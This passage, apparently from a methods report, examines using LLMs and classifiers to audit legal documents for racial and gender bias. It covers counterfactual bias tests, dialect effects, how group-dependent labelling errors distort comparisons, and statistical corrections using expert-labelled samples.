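| Search for exact keywords | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search that allows misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

About 70% of the 739 test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 0.2% of the county's deeds, so perfect precision on the test does not guarantee similar precision across the county's records. The model made no false alarms on the roughly 220 clean pages, but a program with a 1% false-alarm rate would also make none about one time in nine. Over 5.2 million pages, that rate would produce about 52,000 false alarms, compared with the roughly 7,500 deeds with covenants that the researchers report.

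The researchers therefore checked the model's results in use. It had wrongly flagged some "fair housing" clauses from the 1970s, which mention race in order to forbid discrimination, because its training data contained no similar clauses. The researchers discarded flags with a confidence below 75% and any clause containing the words "fair housing". They then read 200 of the remaining flags and found two errors, a precision of about 99% (confidence interval 96.4% to 99.7%).

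The model's sensitivity is less certain because the researchers found many of the labelled pages by searching for words such as "Negro" and "Mongolian", so covenants with unusual wording were probably rarer in the test than in the archive. Before the county adopted the model, two employees read 89,000 pages by hand and found about 400 covenants. Running the model on those pages would be a better test of what it misses, though the employees may have missed some covenants too.

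The claimed saving of 86,500 hours is the time one person would need to read 5.2 million pages at a minute each. Running the model cost $258 in computing. Neither figure includes the time spent labelling the training pages or the time spent by the county's lawyers, who must by law review every redaction and have confirmed more than 4,500 covenants. The saving is still very large, since the model replaced only the search for covenants.

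The results can also be used to audit the past. Ten developers were responsible for about a third of the covenants. The city of San Jose owned a cemetery where the operator sold at least 50 burial plots reserved for the "Caucasian race", so the discrimination was not purely private.

### Scoring laws for women's rights

Unlike a racial covenant, which states whom it excludes, a law can harm women without mentioning them. For example, a pension scheme that requires forty years of unbroken employment disadvantages anyone who stops work to raise children. Finding such provisions requires knowing how people live, and a search for gendered words would miss them.

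The Gender Legislative Index therefore relies on people to read the laws. Its creator, the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), argued for the "quantification" of CEDAW in an article on the index (Vijeyarasa (2021)). According to UTS's *The Gender Legislative Index* (2025), human evaluators and a machine-learning algorithm use criteria derived from the treaty to assess laws in seven areas, including tax, labour and family law. The evaluators answer questions about each law and give it an overall score. A decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of branching questions, then compares their answers with those for every other law in the index and produces the final score.

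UTS says that this comparison removes some of the potential for human bias. It can correct for an evaluator who is much harsher than the others, but not for a view they all share, because the program's standard for a good law comes from their evaluations. If they all overlooked the effect of pension rules on mothers, the final scores would not reflect it.

A good law may also go unenforced. Shanthosh, White and colleagues (2026) argue in *Women's Rights and Gender Equality* that a lack of systematic monitoring tools holds back the CEDAW Committee, and they introduce an index of what governments do. According to the George Institute's *The CEDAW Index*, the project will combine legal and public-health expertise with machine learning to track implementation by country. Because such an index depends on reports about each country, changes in those reports can be mistaken for changes in the country.

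### How human-rights reports become scores

The US State Department, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch publish yearly reports on governments' conduct. For the Political Terror Scale, trained readers score these reports from 1 (secure rule of law) to 5 (terror against the whole population), with a separate score for each source. Another data set, CIRI, scores particular abuses. It classifies torture as frequent if there were 50 or more cases in a year, occasional if there were 1 to 49, and absent if there were none.

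An LLM can apply the same rules to thousands of reports in a day. But it may score a country using its training data instead of the report, either by repeating the country's published score or by drawing on other information about the country. Researchers can test for this by replacing the names of countries and leaders and checking whether the score changes. LLMs that summarise social-work notes raise a similar concern, because they may describe the same needs differently for men and women.

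A more basic problem is that people and LLMs can both count only the abuses that monitors learn of. Suppose a government tortures 200 people in 1985 and monitors learn of 40 cases. In 2005 it tortures 100 people, but monitors have better access and learn of 80. A coder following CIRI's rules would rate torture as occasional in 1985 and frequent in 2005, even though it had halved.

Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors worldwide had come to look harder, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. He thought the average scores based on their reports, which had barely improved since the 1980s, concealed real progress.

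He used a latent-variable model, which estimates something unobservable from several imperfect indicators. Here the unobservable quantity is a government's respect for rights in a given year, *θ*. In simplified form, if higher scores mean better conduct:

probability of a score of *k* or lower = *F*(*α*ₖₜ − *βθ*)

*F* turns any number into a probability, and *β* measures how closely the indicator follows *θ*. The threshold *α*ₖₜ can change from year to year. A higher threshold represents a stricter standard and makes the same conduct more likely to get a low score.

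Because rising thresholds could explain away any decline in the scores, the model needs some measures whose thresholds stay constant. Fariss used records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. Mass killings had become rarer while the report-based scores stayed flat, so the model's estimates indicated that reporting had become stricter and conduct had improved.

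David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018) that the result depends almost entirely on the data on mass killings. When they replaced the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, the model produced the same improvement. When they gave all the indicators similar weight, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his conclusion in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019).

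The random-number test shows how much Fariss's trend relies on one assumption, though it does not prove that standards stayed the same. If governments massacre fewer people and instead imprison and torture more, the model will wrongly show general progress.

In *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs* (2019), Kevin Greene, Baekkwan Park and Michael Colaresi used the text of human-rights reports to look for changing standards. If readers always score the same language the same way, a classifier trained on reports from one period should work on reports from another. The pattern of accuracy they found suggested that standards had changed. Their test is better at detecting changes in how readers score a report than changes in how hard its writers looked for abuses, but the second kind of change matters more for the example of 1985 and 2005.

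### The shortened American reports of 2025

In August 2025 the State Department published much shorter reports on 2024, saying the changes removed redundancy and made the reports more readable. Human Rights Watch pointed out that they omitted whole categories of abuse covered in earlier editions, including abuses against women, LGBT people and people with disabilities. The previous edition had listed credible reports of unlawful killings, torture and enforced disappearances in El Salvador, but in the new one the department said there were no credible reports of significant abuses there.

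A reader who followed the Political Terror Scale's rules and used only this text would have to record a large improvement in El Salvador. A classifier that had learned to associate long lists of abuses with bad scores would make the same mistake for many countries at once. Both would be reading the report correctly, but the apparent improvement came from a change in what the department chose to publish.

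Fariss's model could account for part of this change, since its thresholds can vary from year to year. But each year's thresholds apply to every country, so if the department softened its report on an ally and made its report on a government it disliked harsher, they could not correct for both changes.

If a human-rights report no longer covers violence against women, researchers should record the score as missing rather than as "no abuse". If the report instead denies abuses that it described a year earlier, they can compare it with the reports of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. If only the score based on the American report improves sharply, the most likely explanation is a change in American reporting.

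## Controlled tests of bias in the tools

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes only one detail that ought not to matter, such as a person's gender, name or dialect, and checks whether the tool's answer changes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a standard definition of how a fair tool would behave. In simplified form, for every possible label:

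P(label | text about a woman) = P(label | same text about a man)

The definition compares probabilities because an LLM's answers vary between runs, so a single changed label may be due to chance. A tester needs many pairs of texts and has to check both how many labels change and in which direction.

The test is inexpensive because it needs no expert labels. Without those labels, it can show that a tool's answers are inconsistent but not which answer is right.

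### Blame in 11,270 disputes

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested whether LLMs do the same. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Each post involved one other person, and at least 70% of readers had agreed on the verdict. An LLM rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's and the other person's gender (man or woman). Four models then judged the writer.

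In one post, the writer refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models found the writer not at fault when both were men, but three of the four blamed him when the partner was a woman.

In the table, a change favours women if the writer is no longer blamed when changed to a woman, or is newly blamed when the other person is changed to a woman. The net shift is the share of comparisons that changed in women's favour minus the share that changed against them.

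| Model | Verdicts changed | Changes favouring women | Net shift | Odds of blame if the writer is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (distilled) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 points | 26% lower | 3.5 times higher |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 points | 35% lower | 9.2 times higher |
| Llama-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 points | 52% lower | 8.1 times higher |
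| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 points | 9% lower | 2.7 times higher |

Many of the changed verdicts probably had nothing to do with gender. When the researchers collected five verdicts on each version of 150 posts, GPT-5 mini's answers matched its most common answer only 90% to 93% of the time. Two runs on an identical text would therefore differ about 10% to 20% of the time, which is at least as often as verdicts changed in the main test. But random changes should favour men and women equally often, and 73% of GPT-5 mini's changed verdicts favoured women, so the net shift is a better measure of the bias than the share of verdicts changed.

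The odds ratios look very large next to a net shift of a few points because most posts were not close calls. Odds are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame. Multiplying them by 9.2 raises a 20% chance of blame to 70%, but raises a 1% chance only to about 8%.

Changing one partner's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, and a model might respond to that instead. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romantic partners. By their coefficients, the odds of blame were still 2.1 to 4.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. The smaller effect for women writers remained significant in three of the four models.

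When the other person was a woman, the models also rated her up to half a point higher on a ten-point scale for sympathy and for the harm she had suffered, and about half a point lower for responsibility.

These results don't establish that the models were too hard on people who upset women. In posts where Llama switched to blaming the writer when the other person was changed to a woman, the forum's readers had blamed the writer 44% of the time, compared with 17% in posts where the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, Llama may have been too lenient when the other person was a man.

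### What this would do to an audit of custody rulings

In a dispute between a mother and a father, the two effects add up. The researchers' regression, in simplified form, is:

log-odds of blame = *a* + *b*₁ × woman writer + *b*₂ × woman as other person + *b*₃ × both women

The log-odds of blame are *a* + *b*₂ for a man's conduct towards a woman and *a* + *b*₁ for a woman's identical conduct towards a man. For GPT-5 mini, *b*₂ is 2.22 and *b*₁ is −0.43, so the difference is 2.65 and the odds of blame are about 14 times as high for the man. The same calculation gives ratios of about 3 for Qwen, 5 for DeepSeek and 17 for Llama. This comparison also avoids the problem with same-sex couples, since both versions describe a man and a woman.

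Suppose an auditor uses such a model to classify judges' criticisms of parents as fair or unfair. A judge criticises a father for bringing a child back two hours late, and in another case criticises a mother for the same thing in the same words. The model is more likely to classify the criticism of the mother as unfair. An even-handed judge would then appear biased against mothers, and a judge who favoured mothers could appear fair, because the measured gap between mothers and fathers would include the model's unequal errors.

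The size of the effect may be quite different for judgments. A forum post gives one person's side of the story in everyday language, whereas a judge has heard both sides and writes in the third person about legal duties. In all four models, the effect of the other person being a woman was also weaker in family conflicts than in other conflicts. None of the four was among the strongest models available when the study appeared. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on passages from the judgments in question, using the model and prompt intended for the audit.

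### Shared parenting under Czech law

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real custody case by using a divorce scenario based on Czech family law. They asked four LLMs how the parents should divide their time with the children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers gave one parent one of nine problems at a time, such as heavy drinking or violence. They ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

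The table shows the average share of time that the models gave to the parent with the problem.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards the other parent | 22% | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| Physical harm to the children | 3% | 19% | 2% | 7% |
| Controlling the children's social contacts | 36% | 45% | 37% | 39% |
| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 43% | 63% | 46% | 59% |
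| Intravenous drug use | 15% | 13% | 19% | 16% |

Comparing Adam directly with Eve would be misleading because they differ in more than gender. Eve (or Parent2) took the parental leave and earns less. Most of the 20-point gap for the move to Prague remains without the names, so it probably comes from differences like these. But for violence between the parents, the gap is 17 points with the names and less than one point without them.

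The averages depend heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which assigned a violent Eve 68% of the time with the children and a violent Adam 27%. It also assigned Eve 67% when she had repeatedly hurt the children, compared with 3% for Parent2. The second result is so strange that a recording error seems possible. If the program read a ratio such as 10:90 in the wrong order, a parent assigned 10% would be recorded as receiving 90%. Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the models' full answers, so this is hard to check. They also ran no tests of statistical significance and describe the results as preliminary.

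Even a real gap could reflect either bias in the model or an accurate prediction of what a Czech court would do, since Czech courts gave sole custody to mothers in 64.5% of cases in 2024. A model that favours Eve because it predicts rulings accurately would be useful to a parent who wants a forecast, but it would be a poor standard for judging whether the courts are fair.

### Notes about care and child protection

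Rickman tested LLMs on summarising long documents, a task that auditors may also give them. The documents were social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in London. Meta's Llama 3 produced a version of each with the gender swapped, and four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. This gave 29,616 summaries, which Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* misreports as 29,616 pairs. The article also reports that over half of England's councils use LLMs to support social workers, but not how many use the models in the study.

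Google's Gemma made women's needs sound less serious than men's. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. It described one man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but when the same person was presented as a woman, it wrote "subsequent health complications". The overall difference was smaller than these examples suggest, since words about physical health were only about 5% more common in the summaries about men. Llama 3 showed no significant differences, but it may have had an easier task because it had also cleaned up the wording of all the original texts.

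Results like Gemma's are common. According to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it, although researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds none.

Rickman also tested the measuring tools, in a way any auditor could copy. Before using three sentiment-scoring programs, Rickman ran them on the original notes and their gender-swapped versions. One program gave significantly different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. The scores that the other two gave the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of sentiment in care notes, even though both passed the gender test.

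Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, compared unaltered records of Black and white families, using 3.1 million notes by child-protection workers in one American county. The study used real names in their original documents, but it was not a counterfactual test because the families also differed in their circumstances.

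All the name-finding programs tested missed a larger share of Black clients' names than of white clients' names. In the case notes, the widely used program SpaCy found 73% of white clients' first names and 61% of Black clients'. The best program found 98% and 96%, a gap of less than two points, but it still missed Black clients' names nearly twice as often. A caseworker who used such a program to look for relatives who could take in a child would be more likely to overlook Black relatives than white ones.

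Field and colleagues found little evidence that adding the notes to an existing risk model increased racial disparities. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. With the notes, the gap in false alarm rates between Black and white children fell from 1.1 to 0.4 points. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because only 29% of the test cases had any notes, and among these the gap rose from 2.7 to 6.2 points.

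### Dialect

Like transcripts of hearings and police stops, the notes about Black families often quoted African American English. Field and colleagues cite studies, including Sap and colleagues (2019), which found that toxic-language classifiers are more likely to wrongly label this dialect as offensive. A program that searches hearing transcripts for hostile remarks might therefore flag a Black witness's ordinary speech.

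In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues found that LLMs could show covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. A test that asks a model directly about Black people could therefore miss the prejudice.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada adapted a method from the 1960s in which people rate the same speaker using different accents. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English. Ten LLMs assessed the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady", and found that different dialects could evoke different stereotypes.

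Earlier work compared Standard American English with African American English. These dialects differ in both the race they suggest and their social prestige, so comparing them cannot separate the two influences. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which both suggest a Nigerian speaker but differ in prestige.

Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's output will not catch this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words. A shift in probability affects an audit that counts labels only if it changes some of the labels. It evidently can, since all 19 models in the study described earlier changed their labels depending on the writer's dialect.

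A model might also do worse on a dialect simply because the spelling is unfamiliar. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested this by comparing African American English with translations and with standard text containing random typing errors or unusual capital letters. The dialect lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.1 points, while the other changes lowered it by at most 1.2. *DIA-HARM* (2026) reports that the F1 scores of disinformation detectors fell by 1.4% to 3.6% on dialect text written by people. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that models from Google and OpenAI gave recordings of American and British speakers higher scores than recordings of Chinese and Nigerian speakers reading the same script.

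### Where the bias comes from

An LLM's bias may come from the text used in pretraining (the first stage, in which the model learns to predict words), from the people who label examples, from the instructions in the prompt, or from later training meant to make it safe and helpful. A counterfactual test on a finished model measures the combined effect of all four. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one source and hold the others fixed.

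Pretraining is the most likely source of at least some of the difficulty with dialect. Yang tested nine models that had only been pretrained, and all of them assigned lower probabilities to African American English than to the standard version. The average gap was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, which means the probability of each piece of a word was about 1.75 times lower. This shows unfamiliarity with the dialect, not necessarily prejudice against it. Feeding models the text letter by letter widened the accuracy gap in five models and narrowed it in four. Yang did not train any models, so could not determine when in training the disparities arise.

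Yang also examined ten reward models, programs that score an LLM's answers during later training so that it learns which ones people prefer. Eight gave significantly higher scores to one dialect overall, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Such training is therefore unlikely to correct the problem reliably.

Labellers can introduce bias if they see too little context, according to *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021). To measure this bias in a court study, researchers could give one group of labellers the original passages and another group the same passages with the genders swapped. If the two groups' labels differ, the difference comes from the labellers, because no model has processed the text yet.

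Instructions are the easiest source of bias to test. Sharma and colleagues told three of their models to answer as people from 19 different countries, using three kinds of prompt. In all 57 combinations, each model still assigned more blame when the other person was a woman. Safety training could also be responsible if it makes models more protective of women, but the researchers did not compare models before and after it, so they could not separate its effect from that of pretraining text written by people with the same tendency.

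### Masking gender, and what it costs

Choosing a different tool is sometimes enough to address the bias. Replacing SpaCy with the best name-finding program would reduce the gap in first names from 11 points to less than 2, and Llama 3's summaries did not show the differences found in Gemma's.

Another remedy is masking, which means replacing words that reveal gender with neutral ones, so that "the mother" becomes "the parent". The Czech study in effect tests this, and masking almost eliminated the average gap for partner violence. But some models still treated the two parents differently. Without names, GPT-5 nano gave a violent Parent1 9 points more time than a violent Parent2, while Llama 3.3 gave Parent2 6 points more. Masking also leaves clues, as Harašta and colleagues acknowledge, since a model may infer that the parent who took parental leave is the mother.

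The greater problem for an audit is that masking can remove the stereotype the auditor is looking for. "A good mother would not work such long hours" becomes "a good parent would not work such long hours", which sounds strict but applies to everyone. Some stereotypes survive masking, such as the expectation in *JH v MF* that a person who does not want sex will physically resist. A classifier that received only masked text would miss the stereotypes that masking removes.

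For the same reason, a label that changes with gender is not always a mistake. If a judge writes that a mother "belongs at home with her children", a tool should probably flag a gender stereotype. If the tester changes "mother" to "father", the sentence no longer repeats a familiar stereotype, and a good tool might not flag it. Some texts have no sensible counterpart. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence because swapping the pronouns would not describe a comparable situation, but cases involving domestic violence matter most in audits of family courts.

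An auditor can deal with this by using different versions of the text for different questions. The model can use masked text to label whether a parent broke a court order and what excuse the parent gave, since neither should depend on gender. It needs the original wording to label whether the judge relied on a stereotype. For that question, the auditor could also run the model on the swapped version and have a person read every passage where the two labels differ, without assuming that either is right.

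Masking names to hide race also depends on how well a program finds them. If SpaCy performed for an auditor as it did on the county's case notes, it would leave 39% of Black people's first names in the text, compared with 27% of white people's.

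## How labelling errors distort comparisons between groups

A tool that makes more mistakes about mothers than about fathers can show a difference between them when judges treat both alike. The size of the false difference follows from a short formula:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the share of judgments that the tool correctly flags as biased, and the second is the share it wrongly flags.

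Suppose that 10% of judgments about mothers and 10% of judgments about fathers contain biased language. The tool's sensitivity is 80% for both groups, but its specificity is 90% for mothers and 95% for fathers. It will report these rates:

- mothers: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%
- fathers: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

An auditor would conclude that biased language was 36% more common in judgments about mothers, although the tool's errors produced the whole gap. Collecting more judgments would not correct this. The gap would easily pass a standard significance test with 1,000 judgments in each group, and it would look even more certain with 10,000. Such errors are a realistic worry because all four LLMs in the blame experiment described earlier judged the same conduct more harshly when it affected a woman.

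The same tool can also hide a real gap or reverse it.

| True rate, mothers | True rate, fathers | Reported, mothers | Reported, fathers | Effect of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 12.5% | Create a gap |
| 10% | 16% | 17% | 17% | Hide a gap |
| 10% | 13% | 17% | 14.8% | Reverse a gap |

Differences in specificity matter most when bias is rare, because most judgments are then clean and each clean judgment could be wrongly flagged. In the first row, a five-point difference in specificity creates a gap of 4.5 points, compared with only half a point for the same difference in sensitivity.

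If the tool's error rates are the same for both groups, the errors cannot create a gap, but they do shrink a real one:

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points between them appears as 7. An auditor who finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real one.

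Comparing groups also requires the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Researchers who guess race from names introduce more errors. The usual American method disproportionately labels Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods as white, as Dasanaike notes in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026).

### Correcting the gap, or widening it

An auditor who knows the tool's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

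true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For mothers this gives 0.07 / 0.70, and for fathers 0.075 / 0.75, so both rates return to 10%.

Many published evaluations give only one specificity for the whole test set. If the test set had equal numbers of clean judgments about mothers and fathers, that figure would be 92.5%. The auditor would then subtract 7.5 points of false alarms from both groups, which is too few for mothers and too many for fathers. The subtraction would leave the 4.5-point gap unchanged, and dividing by 0.725 would widen it.

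| | Mothers | Fathers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Tool's report | 17% | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity | 13.1% | 6.9% | 6.2 |

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared a classifier with expert labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The labels recorded which of 19 values, such as security or achievement, each sentence appealed to. When they corrected the classifier's counts with error rates pooled across both kinds of text, the differences between manifestos and news came out 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. The classifier's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. The more common a value was in manifestos than in news, the more often the classifier wrongly flagged it in manifestos. Among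 sentences that lacked one particular value, it wrongly flagged 8.1% in manifestos but only 2.8% in news.

Using separate error rates for manifestos and news removed the distortion on average. But the rates came from small samples and were so imprecise that, of the nine differences that were significant in the expert labels, none was significant in the corrected results.

The classifier's threshold (the probability above which it flags a sentence) also changed the results. Yeste and Rosso's classifier found 39% too few mentions of values at the usual threshold of 0.5, and 28% too many at the threshold that gave the best F1 score. When they chose thresholds that flagged each value as often as the experts did, the total was almost exactly right, but the measured differences between documents with different original languages were still about 40% too small. An auditor could therefore have an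 accurate national rate of biased language and still be wrong about which courts are worst.

### Why high accuracy is no protection

In the example of mothers and fathers, the tool correctly labels 89% of the judgments about mothers and 93.5% of those about fathers. A developer could truthfully advertise an overall accuracy of 91%.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, ran Google's Perspective classifier on 448,000 news-site comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The classifier was right 92% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their own race or ethnicity.

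Running the same regressions with both sets of labels gave different results. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, other things being equal, but this relationship disappeared with the human labels. In another regression, which predicted whether writers mentioned their identity, Perspective's errors hid a relationship that appeared with the human labels.

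TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that labelling errors can bias a result in any direction when they depend on the group. Many researchers believe that labelling errors can only weaken a result, so any effect they find must be real. This is true in a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable and random errors, but it can fail when the regression has more variables or predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

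Even a very accurate tool can distort a regression if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 2% of criminal judgments contain biased language about the victim, and sentences in those cases are 12 months shorter than in comparable cases. A classifier misses biased judgments amounting to 0.3% of the whole collection and wrongly flags clean ones amounting to another 0.5%, so it labels 99.2% of all judgments correctly. But 23% of the judgments it flags are clean, so the flagged cases will have sentences only about 9.2 months shorter than the rest.

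If sentences typically vary by about 24 months, a study of 1,000 judgments would have a margin of error of roughly 10 months, wide enough to include the right answer. With 100,000 judgments, the margin would shrink to about one month, too narrow to include it.

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this for regressions in which a machine-made label is one of the explanatory variables. When errors are few, the bias is proportional to the share of false positives, and the usual confidence interval has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. Whether the labelling errors matter depends on their size relative to the sampling error, which falls as the collection grows. A classifier accurate enough for a thousand judgments may therefore be inadequate for a million.

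They also examined a classifier that identifies job advertisements offering remote work, and estimated how remote work relates to wages in each occupation. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, write that the work shows classifiers with error rates below 1% can produce substantial bias.

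### Choosing the model that gives the wanted answer

LLMs create a further problem because a researcher can try many models and prompts in an afternoon. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much those choices affect conclusions. The paper uses "hacking" to mean reaching a false conclusion, intentionally or not, through the choice of model, prompt or settings.

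Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen LLMs labelled the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, for example whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. They counted a result from LLM labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the human labels did not show, failed to show one that the human labels did show, or reversed the direction of the difference.

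Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. GPT-4o was the most reliable of the 18 models, but its labels showed a difference between groups in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a difference, the labels failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Even when the direction was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 41% on average.

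More accurate labelling reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was no lower in tasks where human readers agreed with one another. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance.

That last finding also means that the 31% somewhat overstates the danger. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. The models are also all old by now, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human readers disagreed, and an auditor of courts cannot leave out the difficult judgments.

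A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

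These figures depend on the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations, and a researcher who tried only three would get a lucky result less often. But trying all 90 takes little work, and readers of the finished study would see only one. A campaign group could report the combination that showed the most bias against mothers, and a judges' association could report the one that showed none.

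Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model, prompt and settings before they begin, and report the results of every combination they try. These steps make deliberate manipulation harder, but a model chosen honestly in advance can still make more mistakes about mothers than about fathers.

### Correcting with a random sample of expert labels

A better protection is to have experts label a random sample of the judgments and use it to measure the tool's errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It gives every judgment a corrected label:

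corrected label = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the predicted label, *Y* is the expert's label (1 for biased, 0 for unbiased), and *π* is the probability that the researchers choose the judgment for an expert to read. *R* is 1 if they chose it and 0 otherwise. If no expert read a judgment, its corrected label is the prediction. If an expert read it, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up to also represent the judgments that no expert read.

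In a collection of 10,000 judgments about mothers, the tool in the earlier example flags 1,700. Experts read 200 at random, so *π* is 0.02 and each judgment they read represents 50. For simplicity, *g* is the tool's own label. In a typical sample, the tool flags 34 judgments, of which 16 are biased and 18 are clean, and it misses 4 biased ones. The errors add up to 4 − 18 = −14, which scales to −14 × 50 = −700 for the full collection. The corrected total is 1,700 − 700 = 1,000 biased judgments, or 10%.

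The tool flags 1,250 of the 10,000 judgments about fathers. A typical sample contains 9 false alarms and 4 misses, so the tool flags 5 too many. Each sampled judgment represents 50, so the auditor subtracts 5 × 50 = 250, which again leaves 1,000. The auditor does not need to assume that the tool makes the same errors about both groups, because each group's sample measures the errors for that group.

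Egami and colleagues calculate *g* with a second model, which is trained to predict the expert's label from the tool's label and other facts about the document. They divide the documents into several parts and make the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model predicts a label it was trained on. Researchers can then use the corrected labels in a regression. Some of these labels are far below zero, but their averages are right.

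The main requirement is that researchers know *π*, the probability of choosing a judgment for expert review, for every judgment, and that it is never zero. Having experts read only the passages a tool has flagged does not meet this requirement, because they never see what the tool missed. Choosing well-known cases does not meet it either, because nobody can say how likely each case was to become well known. Researchers may still choose flagged judgments more often than others if they record the probabilities.

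Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. In its simplest form, the auditor subtracts the tool's average error in a group's expert-labelled sample from the tool's rate for that group. In the example, this is 17% minus 14/200 (7%), or 10%. This method also requires a sample that represents the group.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates the tool's errors and the regression together. In their simulations, it could handle errors that depended on the group, but unlike DSL, it requires the researcher to specify a model of how the errors arise. They also reviewed 48 communication studies that used text classifiers. Only one had corrected for errors, although 85% had reported figures such as precision.

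### What the correction costs

Expert time is the main resource an audit uses, and a tool saves less of it than one might expect from its accuracy. The table compares four ways of using 200 randomly chosen expert labels to estimate the 10% rate for mothers in a very large collection. The margins of error follow from the error rates in the example.

| Method | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|
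| Expert labels alone, ignoring the tool | ±4.2 |
| Estimating sensitivity and specificity from the sample, then solving the formula | ±6.2 |
| Tool's rate plus its average error | ±4.5 |
| DSL, with predictions learned from the sample | about ±3.4 |

Two of the corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the tool would. The simple version of prediction-powered inference gives the tool's flags full weight, although fewer than half of them are right. DSL does better because it estimates that a flagged judgment about a mother has only a 47% chance of being biased.

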